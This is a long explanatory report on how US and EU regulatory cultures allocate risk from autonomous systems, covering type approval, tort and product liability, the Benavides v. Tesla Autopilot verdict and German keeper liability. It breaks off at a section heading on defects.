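# How National Regulatory Cultures Shape the Risk Allocations Built into Autonomous Systems

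## What does it mean to build a risk allocation into a machine?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task with little or no human supervision, such as a self-driving taxi or a software agent that books flights or moves money for its user. These systems sometimes cause harm, and risk allocation is the division of that possible harm, and its cost, between individuals, firms and the public. The law determines much of this division, but engineers build part of it into the machine when they decide how close a car may pass to a cyclist, or how much of a user's money an agent may risk without asking. The United States, the European Union and China, all home to leading developers of these systems, divide the risks differently.

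Six parties can bear a loss. The user rides in the car or gives the agent its instructions. A bystander is someone outside the arrangement, such as a pedestrian at a crossing or a stranger whom a chatbot wrongly calls a criminal. The developer designs the system and the deployer puts it into service. One firm can do both, but a taxi company that buys its driving software from a supplier is only a deployer. An insurer takes on other people's losses in return for a premium. The public bears the losses that fall on none of the others, for example when a state hospital treats a victim who cannot recover the cost.

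Societies allocate these risks at three points: before anyone uses the system, while it operates, and after it has done harm.

### Before use

Someone has to judge whether a new system is fit for the road, and if that judgement is wrong, others may have to live with the system's faults. One of the two established procedures for cars is type approval, used in the European Union, under which an authority must approve a vehicle design before the maker may sell it. The EU's framework law, Regulation 2018/858, covers all new vehicles and brings United Nations vehicle regulations into the EU system, according to a legal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

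Under self-certification, the American system, the maker declares that its product meets the standards, and the authority acts afterwards. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not approve designs. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), makers certify their own vehicles and must use "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA checks compliance later, through a testing programme it has run since 1968. The American Automotive Policy Council, a lobby for US carmakers, describes type approval as "verify-but-trust" and the American system as "trust-but verify". It adds that many carmakers find the American system more stringent, since a maker that bears the responsibility alone will test well beyond the minimum. The lobby is an interested party, but the incentive it describes is real. Self-certification can let a bad design reach the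 street before any official has looked at it, while type approval delays all designs, including good ones that would have saved lives in the meantime.

Where a developer tests a vehicle also determines who bears the risk. A developer that tests on a closed track keeps most of the risk to itself and its staff. American states also permit companies to test self-driving vehicles on public streets, as NHTSA notes, which exposes people who never agreed to take part. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks in Autonomous Vehicle Accident Governance* (2026) records that the ride-hailing company, the technology supplier and the vehicle manufacturer all faced claims over the crash. Those claims followed the harm, but the decision to expose pedestrians to an unfinished system was made before the car went into use.

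In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that makers must run an audited safety management system, demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring it on the road. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer from a vehicle-security company, describes two legal routes for these requirements. One is for international type approval. The other lets a country write the requirements into its own law and enforce them through either type approval or self-certification. The United States can therefore adopt the technical requirements and still let makers certify themselves.

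That persistence is an example of regulatory culture, meaning a jurisdiction's lasting habits in judging, preventing and compensating risk, as distinct from any single law. A legislature can replace a statute in a session, but American self-certification, which rests on a 1966 act, has outlasted many changes in the standards. It is harder to establish how far such habits explain the differences between jurisdictions.

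### During use

Suppose an automated car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road. It can stay in its lane and pass a metre away, which leaves most of the danger with the cyclist. It can cross the centre line and leave two metres, which moves some of that danger to its own passenger and to anyone coming the other way. Or it can wait behind the cyclist until the road is clear, which delays its passenger and the traffic behind. All three may be lawful, and almost always nobody will get hurt. But the car's planning software has to include some way of choosing among them, and a fleet repeats that choice thousands of times a day, so over enough trips a small difference in passing distance affects who gets injured.

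Margishvili (2025), in *Liability for Autonomous Vehicle-Related Damages*, raises a more dramatic case than that of the cyclist: when a crash is unavoidable, does the pedestrian or the passenger receive priority? This dilemma shows the conflict of interests clearly, but it is much rarer than an encounter with a cyclist. A car in use allocates risk mostly through routine settings such as speed, following distance and readiness to brake, which don't look like moral choices when an engineer sets them.

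Software agents also allocate financial risk. If an agent buys the cheapest ticket, which is nonrefundable, the user bears the loss if plans change. Paying extra for a flexible fare moves that risk to the airline.

### After harm

Once someone has suffered a loss, the law determines who pays for it. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a passer-by, whose broken wrist costs $20,000 in treatment and lost wages. Under fault liability, the robot's operator pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, for example by sending the robot out with a worn brake. Under strict liability, the operator pays even if it was careful. Margishvili gives the example of a parent who may be liable for an underage child's driving, however careful the parent was.

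Makers of products often face a narrower rule, strict product liability. Here too, the victim doesn't have to show that the maker was careless, but must show that the product had a defect. If the robot was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect and the accident happened anyway, the victim has no claim against its maker under this rule.

A good claim can also fail for lack of evidence. The burden of proof is the duty to prove a disputed point, so whoever bears it risks losing when evidence is missing. Chambers' *Defective by Design*, an article on the EU's product liability rules, says a claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. Makers usually know far more about their products than the people those products injure. If the robot's log has vanished, the passer-by loses if she bears the burden, but if the maker bears it, the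 maker pays $20,000 for the same accident.

Insurance changes who pays first. Compulsory insurance is cover that the law requires someone, usually a vehicle's owner, to buy, so that a victim can collect even if that person has no savings. Recourse is the right of whoever paid the victim, often an insurer, to recover the money from the party responsible. *Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks in Autonomous Vehicle Accident Governance* explains that under British law, when an authorised car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and may then pursue the firm behind the failure. According to the European Parliament's summary, the EU's new Product Liability Directive also allows recourse between firms, so a business that has compensated an injured person can pursue other businesses liable for the same damage.

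So the party that pays first may not bear the final loss. If recourse works, the developer bears the cost and may pass it to customers through its prices. If recourse fails, perhaps because the insurer cannot prove a defect either, the insurer bears the cost and spreads it across everyone who buys a policy. A comparison of legal systems therefore has to trace the loss beyond the first payment.

Pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from injury or damage to property, often gets separate treatment. If a software agent places a foolish trade, the savings its user loses are pure economic loss. Wages that a passer-by misses because of a broken wrist are not, because they follow from an injury. Cars mostly cause losses through injury or property damage, while chatbots and agents very often cause pure economic loss.

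Liability rules can determine what parts a machine has. *Comparative Analysis of Liability Frameworks for Automated Vehicles*, by Roussou, Kontaxi and colleagues, describes how Germany's Road Traffic Act requires automated cars to store data whenever control changes or the system asks the driver to take over. Carmakers had to install a recorder to show afterwards who was in control and help settle liability.

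### Who is driving?

For cars, nearly all of these rules depend on how much of the driving the human was supposed to be doing. The usual scale has six levels and comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. The table below condenses a plain version from NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*.

| Level | Who drives | What the human must do |
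|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human; the system gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drive and watch the road |
| 1 | The human, with continuous help in steering or speed | Drive and watch the road |
| 2 | The human, with continuous help in both | Drive and watch the road |
| 3 | The system, under set conditions | Be ready to take over on request |
| 4 | The system, within a limited area | Nothing while the system is on |
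| 5 | The system, on all roads and in all conditions | Nothing |

The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Driver assistance (Level 2) helps a human who must keep watching the road. Automated driving does the whole driving task within set conditions, either with a human on call (Level 3) or without one (Level 4). No Level 5 product exists yet.

Two features of the SAE scale matter for liability. A level describes the function that is switched on at a given moment, so one car can be at Level 2 in town and at Level 3 on a motorway ten minutes later. The scale also assigns roles according to how the system is designed, whatever people actually do. In SAE's example, a driver who uses adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road still has the role of driver.

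Level 3 adds its own difficulty, the handover, when control passes between the automated system and a human. It normally begins when the car issues a request to intervene, for instance because the conditions it needs no longer hold. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving* also mentions rare cases, such as a mechanical failure, in which the driver must take over, possibly without a request. Roussou and colleagues compare the EU, the United States and China and find more ambiguity about responsibility at Level 3 than at any other level.

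### Why an attitude to risk belongs in an alignment target

An alignment target is the behaviour, values and attitude to risk that a developer tries to give an AI system. Including an attitude to risk needs more justification than including behaviour and values, because one might suppose that a system with the right values and accurate beliefs would act well without being given one.

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, use a small example to show why an assistant might need to know more than a user's values and the odds. Nate and Kate are each choosing a restaurant. Both value dinner at the fashionable place more than twice as highly as dinner at the dull one. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable place, while a table at the dull one is certain. Nate takes the gamble and Kate books the dull restaurant. Because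 they agree on the values and the odds but still choose differently, an assistant that knew only those things could not serve them both.

The standard theory of rational choice leaves no room for this difference. It ranks an action by its expected utility, the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then summed:

EU(A) = Σ u(A | Sᵢ) · p(Sᵢ)

Here u is the value of doing A if the world is in state Sᵢ, and p is the probability of that state. A coin toss that wins 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails has an expected utility of 4.5. So does a toss that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them. Most people are not, and someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcome will refuse the second toss. Kate's caution could be seen as one more value, a stronger preference for certainty than Nate has. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to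 keep caution separate from values, but the distinction makes little difference to a developer. Either way, the developer has to build the caution into the system, because values for the two dinners do not supply it.

It is harder to decide whose caution the machine should have. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish an agent that acts as its user's proxy, copying the user's attitude to risk, from one that works like an off-the-shelf tool, with an attitude that the developer fixes or tightly limits. A proxy seems right for Kate's dinner, because only she goes hungry if the bet fails. It seems much less right for the car behind the cyclist, because a reckless passenger would be risking someone else's injury. Choosing the car's alignment target, meaning how cautious it is and on whose behalf, therefore also allocates risk during use.

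Language models already differ in how risky their answers are. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models and kept the 29 that were competent and consistent enough to score. A model's answers to a psychological questionnaire about risk, but not its choices between lotteries, predicted how risky its advice was on real people's dilemmas, such as whether to retrain for a new career. Answers from xAI's Grok 4.20 were about four times as likely as those from OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Terra to be rated the riskier ones. Both developers are American, so models from the same country can differ widely.

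*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on tasks in drone navigation, medical triage and investment. Five of them kept almost the same order, from most cautious to boldest, across all three. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The evidence is suggestive at best because there were so few models, but together with the lottery result it counts against treating a model's attitude to risk as a single number that any test can measure.

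Instructions can also shift a model's attitude to risk. In the auctions of *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), telling models to be risk-averse made them bid lower, and telling them to seek risk made Claude, Anthropic's model, overbid heavily. The best bid in that type of auction is the bidder's true valuation, whatever their attitude to risk, so the instructions made the models bid worse. A developer can therefore change a model's risk attitude without getting the conduct it wanted.

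### The standard crash

A single example makes the legal systems easier to compare. A car hits a pedestrian who did nothing wrong, and the pedestrian's injuries cause a loss of $1 million.

In case A, the automated system was doing the whole driving task, and nobody in the car had a duty to watch the road.

In case B, only driver assistance was on, and the driver was not watching. Under SAE's definitions, this person was still driving. But *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* describes how a drive can go from normal to fatal within a few seconds, while a supervisor whose mind has wandered can take tens of seconds to grasp the situation again. The driver may also have misunderstood the car. The FIA, the international motoring federation, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that people can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving. It also holds that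 responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving, which covers case A but leaves case B open.

The two cases look identical from the pavement. Telling them apart requires data from the car, and the pedestrian has none, though an automated vehicle produces about 3,600 gigabytes an hour by one common estimate.

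## Who pays in the United States?

In the United States, courts decide who bears the loss from a crash, mostly under state tort law, the law of civil wrongs. An injured pedestrian who sues can get the car's data through discovery, a procedure that lets each side demand documents, testimony and electronic records from the other. By the time anyone sues, the maker has certified that the vehicle meets federal standards and, if the car drives itself, a state has allowed it onto the road. When crashes accumulate, the federal regulator, NHTSA, can investigate and press the maker to recall the model, but a recall only repairs the cars and does not compensate anyone for the crashes.

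The federal standards leave much for the courts to decide. In 2019 they contained no test for a system like Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. Even where a standard applies, meeting it does not by itself protect a carmaker from a lawsuit, because the 1966 act that established self-certification preserves claims under the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case. A carmaker can therefore sell a new feature without government approval and have a jury find the design defective years later.

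### What does the victim have to prove?

The oldest claim is negligence, the American form of fault liability. It works well against a driver who was looking at a phone, since any juror knows what careful driving involves. It is much harder to use against a carmaker, because an injured pedestrian has to show what a careful engineering team would have done differently, and the carmaker holds most of the relevant documents.

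Under strict product liability, the pedestrian does not have to prove that the maker was careless, but she must still show a defect. Judge Beth Bloom set out Florida's two tests for a design defect when she sent a case about Autopilot to trial (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, in its intended use or in any use the maker could reasonably foresee. This test helps victims when a maker's bold advertising has raised expectations. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and that without it the product was not reasonably safe. This test favours makers, or at least plaintiffs who can afford to have an alternative design worked out.

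Under both tests the plaintiff bears the burden of proof and needs expert witnesses. She must show that the defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injury, so the maker wins if the probabilities are evenly balanced. Florida also judges a design by the technical knowledge available when the maker built it, a rule central to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which a business coalition filed in support of Tesla. A presumption sometimes lightens the plaintiff's burden by allowing jurors to infer a defect from certain malfunctions. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017.

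A claim for failure to warn depends on what the maker told its customers. Bystanders never see those warnings, so a pedestrian has to argue that a better one would have changed the driver's behaviour. Makers have an advantage because warnings are cheap to print and the law doesn't require them for obvious dangers. Tesla told Judge Bloom that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without paying attention. According to EVMagz, she doubted that a manual on the car's touchscreen is an effective way to warn drivers about Autopilot.

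More than one party is often to blame. Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility, and states differ on how much each must then pay. In Florida, each defendant generally owes only its own percentage, which helps a carmaker that can point to a distracted driver. If the driver cannot pay his share, the victim goes without it. In California, a defendant with any share of the fault may have to pay all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only its own percentage for pain and suffering. This rule favors the victim and leaves the carmaker to recover the driver's share from him.

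Juries can also add punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of repaying a loss. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence for these, a higher standard than for compensation. The defendant must also have shown a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter", according to a state supreme court ruling that Tesla (2025) quoted in its motion against the Autopilot verdict. State law normally limits the award to three times the compensation. Florida does not let a company insure against punitive damages for its own misconduct, so the firm and its shareholders bear the cost. Only the few victims whose lawyers find damning evidence benefit from these awards.

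Victims can collect on any of these claims only if the defendant can pay, and American states require drivers to carry little insurance. California's minimum cover for injuring one person is $30,000, and Arizona's is $25,000. Florida has long let most drivers go without cover for injuries to other people, though they must insure some of their own medical costs. Low limits keep motorists' premiums down, but they leave badly injured victims to fall back on health insurance, savings or public programmes. Low limits also give a victim's lawyer a strong reason to look for a carmaker to sue.

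### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was on his way home from work in a Tesla Model S, travelling from Boca Raton, Florida, to the Key Largo area. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that he had switched on Autopilot and was on the phone trying to book a flight. He dropped the phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at about 62 miles an hour, pushing it into two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

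The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) summarises evidence that supported both sides. McGee had pressed the accelerator, taking the car above Autopilot's limit of 45 miles an hour on that road. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and he later accepted that driving safely was his job. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alert or brake. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off the emergency braking.

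Tesla's records also showed that McGee had misused Autopilot, collecting 23 "strikeouts" in the three months he had owned the car. A strikeout disables Autopilot after a driver ignores its warnings. He often restored it by pulling over, shifting into park and then back into drive. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use. The owner's manual limited the steering function to highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let him use it on a rural two-lane road where pedestrians often walked.

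The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked geofencing to block Autopilot on that road, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They pointed out that General Motors already confined its rival system, Super Cruise, to suitable roads. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates crashes but cannot order changes, had recommended such limits in 2017, and Tesla had not responded.

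Tesla answered that no car in the world in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that a car which brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. That is a fair objection to the third feature, but it doesn't apply to geofencing or to the longer lockout after a strikeout that one of the plaintiffs' experts proposed. Causation was the weaker part of the plaintiffs' case. Their experts conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot. Judge Bloom replied that an injury can have several causes, and jurors could find that Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent.

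The judge dismissed the manufacturing-defect and negligent-misrepresentation claims. The design-defect and failure-to-warn claims went to trial, and the plaintiffs could seek punitive damages, as Claims Journal (2025) reported. Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. In this case, the person killed had no connection to the car, as Marquette University Law School observed.

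In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, and valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million ($19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo), and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The punitive award is nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation and about 0.02% of the company's value, which the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) puts at roughly $1 trillion.

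McGee's 67% share is about $86 million. He was not a defendant at the trial because the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled for an undisclosed sum. Under Florida's rule, they cannot collect his share from Tesla, and few motorists could pay anything close to that amount. Without the punitive damages, the victims would therefore probably have borne most of the loss the jury calculated.

Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, much less than the verdict. In February 2026 Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

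The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want judgment for Tesla or a new trial. Failing that, they ask the court to strike out the punitive damages or cut them to three times the compensation, arguing that excessive awards deter useful innovation. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing the maker when the driver is primarily responsible.

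Before the trial, the two sides agreed to limit punitive damages to three times compensation, but IEN's *Jury Orders Tesla to Pay More than $240 Million* reports that they dispute which compensation counts. Three times Tesla's own share would be about $128 million, bringing its total bill to roughly $170 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is based on the whole $129 million, which would make it $387 million and let the award stand. Tesla also argues that the federal Constitution bars punitive damages greater than its share of compensation, which would reduce its total to about $85 million. The appeal was pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

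### State licences and federal bills

Benavides concerned driver assistance, which licensed motorists can use in any state. For automated driving, a company needs a state's permission, and the requirements vary widely. California issues separate permits for testing and deployment, and requires $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee. Its Department of Motor Vehicles can also take permits away. In October 2023, it suspended those of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

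Arizona relies mainly on a company's written assurances. Texas was similarly permissive until a 2025 law required state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, though this still rests largely on the company's own declarations. Florida treats the automated system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, but software owns nothing, so someone else has to pay for any harm. Florida also requires $1 million of cover for robotaxis on a ride-hailing network, which leaves a pedestrian hit by one much better placed to recover compensation than one hit by an ordinary driver.

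Florida Senate Bill 1616, from the Republican senator Tom Leek, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee on 13 March 2026, but Electrek notes that Leek can file it again. If the bill had been law in 2019, jurors might still have blamed Tesla for the Key Largo crash, but the $200 million in punitive damages would have been far harder to win.

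In Congress, the main proposal is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill named after one that the House passed in 2017 but the Senate never voted on. As introduced, it would require makers of automated vehicles to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the road. Some federal standards assume a human driver, so a car without a steering wheel needs an exemption from them. The bill would raise the number of exempt vehicles a maker may sell each year from 2,500 to 90,000. In return for federal oversight, states would lose the power to set their own performance rules. A narrower bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2025, would restrict automated systems to the conditions they were designed for, which is close to what the plaintiffs in Benavides said Tesla should have done.

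Federal rules can block some tort claims even when Congress has preserved the right to sue. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a suit over a car without an airbag because regulators had deliberately let makers choose between airbags and other restraints. Similarly, if regulators wrote a detailed national standard for automated driving and chose to permit a particular design, a victim might no longer be able to argue to a jury that the design was defective.

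### Is it wise to leave so much to the courts?

The best argument for tort law is that it can uncover what a maker knows. Discovery brought out McGee's strikeouts and the list of objects his car had detected. Electrek reported that Tesla told the plaintiffs certain crash data did not exist, and that an independent researcher then recovered it. The court found no bad faith before the trial, a point Tesla stresses in its motion, but in October 2025 Judge Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. A regulator relying on the maker's own account might never have seen the data.

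The case is a less impressive example of finding a hidden defect, because the National Transportation Safety Board had publicly described the main problem two years before the crash. The lawsuit added a detailed record of how the problem occurred in one car, and an award of damages.

Tort law also lets courts hear claims about driver assistance, and now chatbots, before a legislature has written any rules. The drawback is that the first people a product injures are the ones who discover its defects.

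The system does worst on speed. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and the appeal was still pending after more than seven. The federal agencies were also slow. NHTSA began looking at Autopilot in 2017, but Tesla didn't recall its cars until December 2023, after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. The recall covered just over two million cars but still did not confine Autopilot to suitable roads, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry after noting 20 further crashes.

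Results are also uneven. Jeremy Banner died in Florida in March 2019, eight weeks before the Key Largo crash, when his Tesla drove under a truck with Autopilot on. In 2025 a state appeals court ruled out punitive damages in his family's case, while a federal jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages for the Key Largo crash. Tesla says the evidence on punitive damages was materially identical in the two cases. Judge Bloom disagreed that the state ruling settled the matter, but a carmaker could learn very little from the two cases about its own exposure. Most similar suits against Tesla never reached a verdict because judges dismissed them or the company settled. Confidential settlements compensate victims but can keep the evidence from the public.

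Business groups also argue that large verdicts punish manufacturers for adding safety features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in its brief that Tesla would have faced no such claim if it had sold a car without driver assistance, so the sensible response is to offer fewer of these features. The brief contains little evidence that manufacturers would do this, and they could address the jury's complaint in other ways, such as restricting where the feature works.

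### The standard crash in an American court

In case A, the automated system was driving when the car hit the pedestrian and caused her $1 million loss. If the car was a robotaxi, she can sue its operator for negligence and its developer for a defective design, though these may be the same firm. In Florida, she can bring the design claim even if she never bought or used the product, because the state's supreme court extended strict product liability to bystanders in 1976.

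She must prove both claims, though the consumer-expectation test helps her because ordinary people expect a driverless car to stop for someone in plain view. If she wins, the company or its insurer can pay the full $1 million, and a taxi firm that pays may be able to recover the money from its software supplier. But if a parked van hid her until it was too late for any car to stop, there may be no negligence or defect, and she would bear the whole loss along with her health insurer or the public.

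In case B, only driver assistance was on and the driver was not watching the road. His negligence is easy to prove, but collecting damages from him may be hard. To recover from the carmaker as well, the pedestrian has to prove, as the Benavides plaintiffs did, that the design or the warnings were defective and that the defect was a substantial factor in the crash.

The table below is for a driver with $30,000 of insurance and no other money, and a jury that divides fault as in Benavides. In the California row, $600,000 of the loss is medical costs and lost wages, and $400,000 is pain and suffering. The maker there owes all of the $600,000 and 33% of the $400,000.

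| Outcome in case B | Maker pays | Driver's insurer pays | Left with the victim, her health insurer or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cannot prove a defect | $0 | $30,000 | $970,000 |
| She proves one, under Florida's rule | $330,000 | $30,000 | $640,000 |
| She proves one, under California's rule | $732,000 | $30,000 | $238,000 |

These sums leave out punitive damages, which she could seek only with evidence of something much worse than a poor design. They also leave out legal costs. Injury lawyers in the United States commonly take about a third of what they recover, so under Florida's rule a successful pedestrian would keep about $240,000 of the $360,000 she collects, before paying her expert witnesses.

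## Who pays in the European Union?

In Florida or California, an injured pedestrian has to prove that a driver was negligent or a car was defective before anyone owes her money. In Germany she usually doesn't have to prove either, because whoever keeps a car on the road is liable for the injuries it causes, even if they were careful. They must also carry insurance worth millions of euros to cover those injuries. Lawyers still argue over whether the driver or the software was to blame, but mostly in disputes between companies after the victim has been paid.

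The EU has no liability statute for automated vehicles and relies on several layers of older law (Dao, 2026, *Attributing Liability for Autonomous Vehicles*). EU rules determine which vehicles a manufacturer may sell, and they require insurance for those vehicles. Each member state has its own law on who is liable for a traffic accident. EU product liability law determines when the loss shifts to the manufacturer.

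### Approval and insurance

In August 2022, the European Commission adopted Regulation 2022/1426, which added a procedure for driverless vehicles to the EU's type-approval system. Dao notes that this was the first time EU law allowed the approval of vehicles with no driver on board, or even no driver's seat. The manufacturer must have its safety management audited, let the authority test the vehicle, and report on safety after the sale. It must also justify the level of risk it considers acceptable, for which the regulation gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each running ten hours a day, would take a little under three years to reach ten million hours.

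As adopted, the procedure covered only small series, which for passenger cars meant at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. Approval also doesn't allow a vehicle to operate everywhere, because member states control their own roads.

The second layer, the Motor Insurance Directive of 2009, requires vehicle owners to carry liability insurance. For injuries, the minimum cover is now €1.3 million per victim or €6.45 million per accident, compared with $30,000 per victim in California. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, and each member state has a fund for people hit by uninsured or untraceable cars. An insurer pays only what its customer owes under national law, so compulsory insurance alone does not compensate traffic victims regardless of fault, although Dao writes that it does. French law is among the most generous to pedestrians. Under a 1985 act, a motorist cannot even plead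 force majeure against them.

### The German keeper, driver and supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act, which dates from 1909, puts strict liability on the vehicle's keeper, the person or firm that runs it on their own account. This is usually the registered owner for a family car and the fleet company for a robotaxi. The keeper must pay for injury and property damage caused by the vehicle's operation. The main defence against a pedestrian's claim is force majeure, an outside event so extraordinary that no reasonable care could have prevented the harm. Until 2002 a keeper could also avoid liability by proving that even an ideal driver would have had the accident. Parliament then abolished that defence for claims by pedestrians, so a keeper now has to pay even if the driving software made no mistake.

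In return, the Act limits what a keeper owes without fault. The caps per accident are €5 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage. In 2017, Parliament doubled both, to €10 million and €2 million, for harm caused by the use of an automated driving function. A victim who can prove carelessness may claim under the civil code, which has no cap.

German law presumes that the driver was at fault, so the driver has to prove otherwise. The 2017 amendment adapted this rule to Level 3. While the system is driving, the driver may look away from the road but must stay alert enough to take back control without delay. The driver must do so when the system signals a takeover request or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer handle the driving. Drivers may therefore read email if they take over promptly on request, but they are probably at fault if they keep reading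 after the car has begun to swerve. The Act doesn't specify a response time in seconds, so a court has to decide afterwards whether the circumstances were obvious and whether the driver responded quickly enough.

Whoever switches on a Level 3 system still counts as the driver, so the keeper's strict liability, which protects pedestrians and passengers, does not cover that person. If the system steers into a wall, an injured passenger can claim from the keeper's insurer, but the injured driver generally has to prove a case against the manufacturer or rely on their own accident insurance.

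A second amendment, in 2021, allowed Level 4 vehicles to operate in defined areas. According to the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, it was meant to move them from testing to regular operation. The law requires a human technical supervisor instead of a driver. The supervisor can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres remotely, but doesn't have to watch every vehicle continuously. If a parked lorry blocks the lane, for example, the car can propose driving around it across a solid line and wait for the supervisor's consent. The law also forbids accident-avoidance systems from weighing lives by personal characteristics.

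Dao explains that supervisors are liable only under the general law of fault, without the presumption that applies to drivers. This makes little difference to a pedestrian, since the keeper remains strictly liable and must insure the supervisor too. The Act exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres an hour from strict liability. Because this would have covered many driverless shuttles, Parliament removed the exemption for such vehicles while they drive themselves.

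In its bill for the 2021 law, the German government assumed that keepers would be companies and expected no private citizens to keep such vehicles in the foreseeable future. According to a paper of the Bundesrat (2022), the chamber of the German states, complying with the operating rules that followed would cost commercial keepers about €10.5 million a year and manufacturers €0.8 million. These forecasts were for an industry that barely existed and leave out the cost of accidents, but they show how much of the routine work of safety Germany gave to the operator.

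### When does the loss reach the manufacturer?

An insurer that has paid a victim can seek recourse against the carmaker. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024; Directive 2024/2853) makes this easier. It replaces a 1985 directive but keeps strict product liability. Anyone who takes over the victim's rights, such as an insurer, can also use it. In ordinary traffic accidents, its help with evidence may therefore benefit motor insurers more often than victims.

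The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, which left products first sold on that day under neither directive. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) fixed this by making the date one day earlier. Cars already on the road stay under the old rules, though an update large enough to count as a substantial modification might bring an older car under the new ones.

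The directive needs national legislation to take effect between private parties, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass it. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), Germany adopted its act on 8 October, while Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December. A victim in a state that misses the deadline cannot enforce the directive against a carmaker. She has to rely on the old national act, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows. She may also have a claim against the state for the delay.

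#### Products, makers and damage

Lawyers disputed for years whether software was a product under the 1985 rules. The new directive defines it as one, whether it runs in a car, on a phone or in the cloud. A developer of driving software therefore counts as a manufacturer, as does the carmaker that installs it. If the software is defective, the victim can claim the whole loss from either of them. Information is not a product, and the directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

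When the maker is based outside the EU, its importer is liable too, so a pedestrian hit by an imported car doesn't have to collect from a company in California or Shenzhen. A firm that builds a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, which matters for robotaxis because a company that develops and runs its own fleet may never sell a car.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It applies only to damage suffered by natural persons, and it excludes pure economic loss and damage to property used exclusively for work.

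#### What counts as a defect

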